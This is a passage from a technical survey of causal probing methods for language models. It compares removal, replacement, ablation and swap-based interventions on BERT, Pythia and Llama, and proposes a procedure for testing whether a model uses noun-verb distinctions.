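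The purpose of the pairs is to separate the effect of a property from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Let r be the vector a model computes for the noun. The simple estimate of gender's effect is the average of r over masculine nouns minus its average over feminine nouns. The paired estimate uses both versions of every sentence:

average of [r(masculine version) − r(feminine version)].

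Suppose masculine gender adds 2 to some number in the vector, and a sports context adds 4. If 75% of the masculine nouns but 25% of the feminine ones occur in sports articles, the simple estimate of gender's effect is 2 + 4 · (0.75 − 0.25) = 4. The paired estimate is 2, because both versions of each sentence have the same context.

Mean projection deletes the direction given by the simple estimate, so comparing that estimate with the paired one indicates how much unrelated content the projection also removes. For nouns in multilingual BERT, the cosine similarity between the two estimates was 0.96 for number but 0.80 for gender. About 8% of the squared length of the deleted direction therefore lies outside the paired estimate for number, and 36% for gender. Errors in the edited sentences may account for some of the difference. These results don't establish whether part of speech behaves more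 like number or gender.

Amini and colleagues also tested the effect on predictions in a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They masked a noun, determiner or adjective and compared the predicted words before and after editing the sentence to change the property. They then added the average paired difference to the vector at the mask in the unedited sentence. This fixed shift closed between 56% and 86% of the gap between the predictions for the original and edited sentences.

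Ordinary probes on a vector representing the whole sentence identified the noun's gender with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to around 60% on data that included the edited sentences. They had therefore relied heavily on context that correlates with gender.

### Why parts of speech are harder to edit

The method only works if the same word can take either value of the property. Amini and colleagues changed gender only for nouns that refer to people or animals, because a noun like "puente" (bridge) is always masculine. Part of speech is even harder to change, because turning a word like "the" into a verb means replacing it with another word, which has its own meaning and frequency.

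*Everyone Was Right* (2026) concludes that word representations in language models are both abstract and tied to the individual word. It compares noun and verb uses of the same form, but only 78 forms in its data occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. Even for these forms, switching between noun and verb use means changing the neighbouring words, whereas activation patching can keep the visible words fixed.

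Input tests therefore cover different words from those most affected in removal experiments. New-word tests use nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the classes that gain new members easily, while the harm that remains in BERT under LEACE falls mostly on determiners. Success on new words like "blick" therefore can't confirm that BERT predicts "the" using a determiner category.

New words could be used to test the role of a specific direction in a model's input vectors. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an", describes made-up tokens whose input vectors differ only along the direction that encodes the relevant sound. If the model's choice of article changes with a token's position along that direction, memorised preferences for particular words can't be the reason. For parts of speech,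 a researcher could vary new tokens along the direction that separates nouns from verbs and measure whether the predicted next word shifts from "is" to "me".

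## How the methods compare, and how to run a test

A few studies have tried several methods on the same models and sentences. They mostly change grammatical number or sentence structure, and none changes a word's part of speech. They still help in choosing a method because they measure how closely an edit matches what the researcher intended.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal with replacement in BERT. They scored each edit with validation probes, which are classifiers not used to make the edit. They trained these probes on separate, unedited sentences, sampled so that the target property and a second property were independent. Otherwise, a probe for one property could partly rely on the other.

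The scores use total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Let p be the validation probe's distribution over the k values of the target property after the edit. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed that property:

- for replacement, 1 − TV(p, t), where t gives the intended value a probability of 1
- for removal, 1 − (k/(k − 1))·TV(p, u), where u gives every value the same probability.

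Selectivity measures how far the edit left another property alone. If q and q′ are the probe's distributions for that property before and after the edit, then

selectivity = 1 − TV(q′, q)/m,

where m is 1 minus the smallest probability in q, the largest distance possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that changes nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

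Suppose an edit is meant to turn a verb into a noun. If the validation probe then gives "noun" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the same edit lowers the probability of "singular" from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is about 0.82.

Canby and colleagues edited the number of the subject in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The second property was the number of the noun just before the mask ("keys"). Three of the six methods change the vector by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes 40 small steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table gives the last-layer scores at the strength that made each method most reliable.

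| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

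Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and no method did well on both at every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's answers more. Before the edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time, but after AlterRep it chose the wrong one almost every time, as we would expect if it uses the subject's number.

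Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be effective for causal probing. The comparison between AlterRep and INLP supports this conclusion, since both used the same classifiers. But removal's low completeness doesn't necessarily mean that information about number survived. Suppose that after an edit, a validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for half the words and 0.1 for the other half, regardless of their number. The probe then gets no information about number from the vectors, yet completeness is only 1 − 2·0.4 = 0.2. Even a probe that always returned the frequencies in the test data, 69.8% singular and 30.2% plural, would score only about 0.60.

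The comparison doesn't retrain the probes, on the grounds that the language model can't adapt to the edit either. If a fixed probe can still detect some grammatical number information in the vector, BERT may be able to as well. This is a fair argument about the model's behaviour, but a newly trained probe is a better test of whether the information is gone. The comparison also leaves out LEACE and mean projection, and it measures selectivity for only one other property.

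High scores don't guarantee a good test of whether a model uses the information, either. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to a method that edits without a probe. To change "is" to "are", the method moves the final vector along the difference between the two words' output vectors. On agreement sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and 0.42 for FGSM. But this edit favours "are" over "is" in any model with this kind of output layer, whether or not the model uses grammatical number. A test of part of speech therefore needs a direction found without using the words whose probabilities the edit should change.

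### Ranking directions by their effect

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares ways of finding a direction to swap. Its benchmark has 29 tasks, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns, words such as "any" that need a negative context, temporarily misleading sentences, and long-distance dependencies. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words, such as "The guard behind the managers" (is) and "The guards behind the managers" (are).

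They copied the component along one direction from the source sentence into the base sentence. If y_b is the word that fits the base and y_s the word that fits the source, the effect is the log odds-ratio

log [ (p(y_b)/p(y_s)) · (p′(y_s)/p′(y_b)) ],

where p is the model's distribution for the base sentence before the swap and p′ the one after it. Zero means no change in the preference between the two words. In the toy model with w = −3, changing "suit" from verb to noun moves the score s from 4 to −2, so the effect is 6.

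The researchers fitted each direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others, using Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the average effect at the word position where it was largest, then averaged these values over layers.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effects at every size. Since it trains directly on the model's output, the researchers added a control for arbitrary mappings. They replaced the two correct next words with "dog" and "give", kept the same two groups of sentences, and subtracted each method's effect on this task from its effect on the real one. (They call the difference selectivity.)

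| Method | 14M, effect | 14M, minus control | 6.9B, effect | 6.9B, minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
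| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the control, the linear probe outperforms DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more. DAS can find a direction that makes the model output "dog" or "give", arbitrary words that have no connection to the sentences in ordinary English. It even found effects in a model with random initial weights. The probe is less able to do this because it learns only to separate the two groups of sentences. The probe's score can exceed the original effect because a swap sometimes shifts the arbitrary words in the opposite direction.

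Linear discriminant analysis probably does badly because it multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the adjustment that also leads INLP to delete the wrong directions. Estimating that matrix from 400 examples makes the results even worse for a large model. The probes did best with a strong penalty on large weights, which raised the effect from 1.72 to 2.70 in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues don't settle why, but with two equally common classes, such a penalty pulls the probe's direction towards the difference in means.

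In one of the tasks, the two sentences need next words of different categories. "What the young man did was" should be followed by a verb such as "make", and "What the young man ate was" by a word such as "for". In Pythia-31M, swapping the difference in means had an effect of 3.76. But the model was right on only 63% of the examples, and because "did" and "ate" are both verbs, the result concerns how sentence structure affects the next word and doesn't isolate a part-of-speech value.

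### Locating variables in larger models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar comparison on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It tests whether swapping part of a vector changes the answer as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. One task involves a city's country, continent and language. Half of its test prompts are about an attribute other than the one swapped, so a good edit must not change those answers.

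For a city's continent in Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy over layers was 75% for DAS, 68% for a learned selection of the vector's coordinates, 64% for a selection of sparse features and 53% for swapping the whole vector. Across the benchmark, sparse features generally did no better than coordinates, so a sparse "noun" feature may not be a better target than a direction fitted to the part-of-speech tags.

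The benchmark also includes two-digit addition, where the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. Accuracy with DAS was 31% in Gemma-2-2B, which they describe as chance level, and 54% in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. A failed search for a part-of-speech direction would leave the same two possibilities.

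*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear maps in a later competition on this benchmark, though only one team entered this part. Nonlinear maps may find variables that rotations miss. But Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, so such a gain needs a control for arbitrary mappings before it counts as evidence that the network uses a variable.

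### Choosing a design

These comparisons rank methods within a few designs. The designs themselves test different claims, so a researcher usually needs more than one.

| Design | What the researcher changes | Question it answers | Direct result on part of speech | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Nothing in the model | Can a classifier recover the tag? | A linear probe recovers 84.40% of coarse tags from masked BERT | The model may not use what the probe finds |
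| Removal | Directions that separate the tags | Do predictions depend on those directions? | LEACE lowers masked BERT's word accuracy from 56.98% to 50.44% (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | The edit also removes correlated features, especially word identity |
| Replacement | The value of the category | Do predictions change to fit the new value? | None in a pretrained model; editing BERT's parse shifts predictions between word classes | The edit may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
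| Ablation | Selected neurons or sparse features | Does the output depend on those units? | Disabling 5,228 neurons in Llama-3-8B changes the predicted category in 41.2% of cases, against 3.6% for random neurons | The units may influence predictions in general |
| Input tests | The words in the text | Does the model extend a category to new words? | BERT-large scores 67% to 88% on pairs of categories after one example of each | Success doesn't locate the category or rule out analogy with stored examples |

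### A procedure for one model

A researcher with access to a model's weights can combine these designs. The most informative target is the part of speech of the word just read, because completely removing information about the next word's part of speech would harm any accurate model. The following procedure tests whether a left-to-right model uses the difference between nouns and verbs.

1. Collect sentences in which the same forms occur equally often as nouns and as verbs, and have people check the tags. Vary the words before them, as in "the suit", "her new suit", "they suit" and "colours that suit", so that a determiner isn't the only sign of a noun. Treebanks contain few forms with enough examples of both uses, so templates like those in CausalGym will probably be necessary. Keep separate word forms for fitting the edits, training the validation probes and testing.

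2. Probe the vector at the ambiguous word in every layer. A table of each word's usual tag would score only 50% on these balanced data, and testing on unseen forms shows whether the probe has learned more than the training words. For a full tag set, compare the score with one for random tags.

3. Remove the distinction from one layer, then from that layer and all later ones in case the model recomputes it. With a few thousand sentences, mean projection is the simpler choice, since LEACE's covariance matrix would have about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. Test several layers, because, as *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) notes, not every layer encodes the property.

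4. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on edited vectors, and test them on edited vectors from other sentences. They should all score about 50%. If only the linear probes fail, an unchanged output can't rule out use of the category. Measure selectivity for word identity, grammatical number and the category of the preceding word.

5. Compare the change in the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, with the changes from many random edits that move each vector equally far. Also remove a correlated property, such as whether the preceding word is a determiner. If that does as much harm, the loss isn't specific to nouns and verbs.

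6. Swap the noun and verb values along the difference in means, leaving the text unchanged. Let V be the total probability of words such as "me", "him" and "us", and N that of words such as "is", "was" and "has". Turning a verb into a noun should lower log(V/N), and the reverse swap should raise it. If the researcher uses DAS instead, the same swap has to beat a control with arbitrary next words.

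7. Repeat the swap with made-up words in contexts such as "they blick" and "the blick", using the direction fitted to real words. A change in the predicted direction would then be hard to attribute to memorised word combinations.

We can measure the swap's effect as a fraction of the natural difference between the two uses. If log(V/N) averages 4 after verbs and −2 after nouns, and changing verbs to nouns lowers it to 1, the swap has closed half the gap. The swap need not close the whole gap, because the model can still use the surrounding words.

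### What would count against dependence

The researcher should decide how to interpret the results before running the test. Otherwise, with many layers and positions to choose from, some edit will probably have the expected effect by chance. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layer and the strength of the edit using one set of word forms, then report the result on another.

If a test finds no dependence, we need evidence that it could have detected dependence. The same procedure should work for a property that the model is known to use, such as the subject's number when it predicts "is" or "are". If swapping number also has no effect, the method has failed, and the result for nouns and verbs is little evidence against dependence.

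Suppose that the check on number succeeds. The following combination, at all the layers tested, would count against the model's use of the noun-verb distinction at the ambiguous word:

- Nonlinear probes can't recover the category after removal.
- Removal changes the output no more than random edits of the same size.
- Swaps in both directions close less than 5% of the natural gap, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

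The 5% threshold is a judgement about which effects are small enough to ignore, and it should be no lower than the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. An effect below the threshold would not rule out that the model stores the category at other positions.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to interpret mixed outcomes. If removal harms predictions but swaps don't change them as expected, the harm is more likely due to damage or a correlated feature than to the loss of part-of-speech information. If swaps work for the forms used to fit the direction but not for unseen forms, the direction probably encodes those particular words. If swaps work for unseen real words but fail for made-up ones like "blick", the researcher should check whether a probe can recover the made-up word's category, since the model may not have inferred it from the context.
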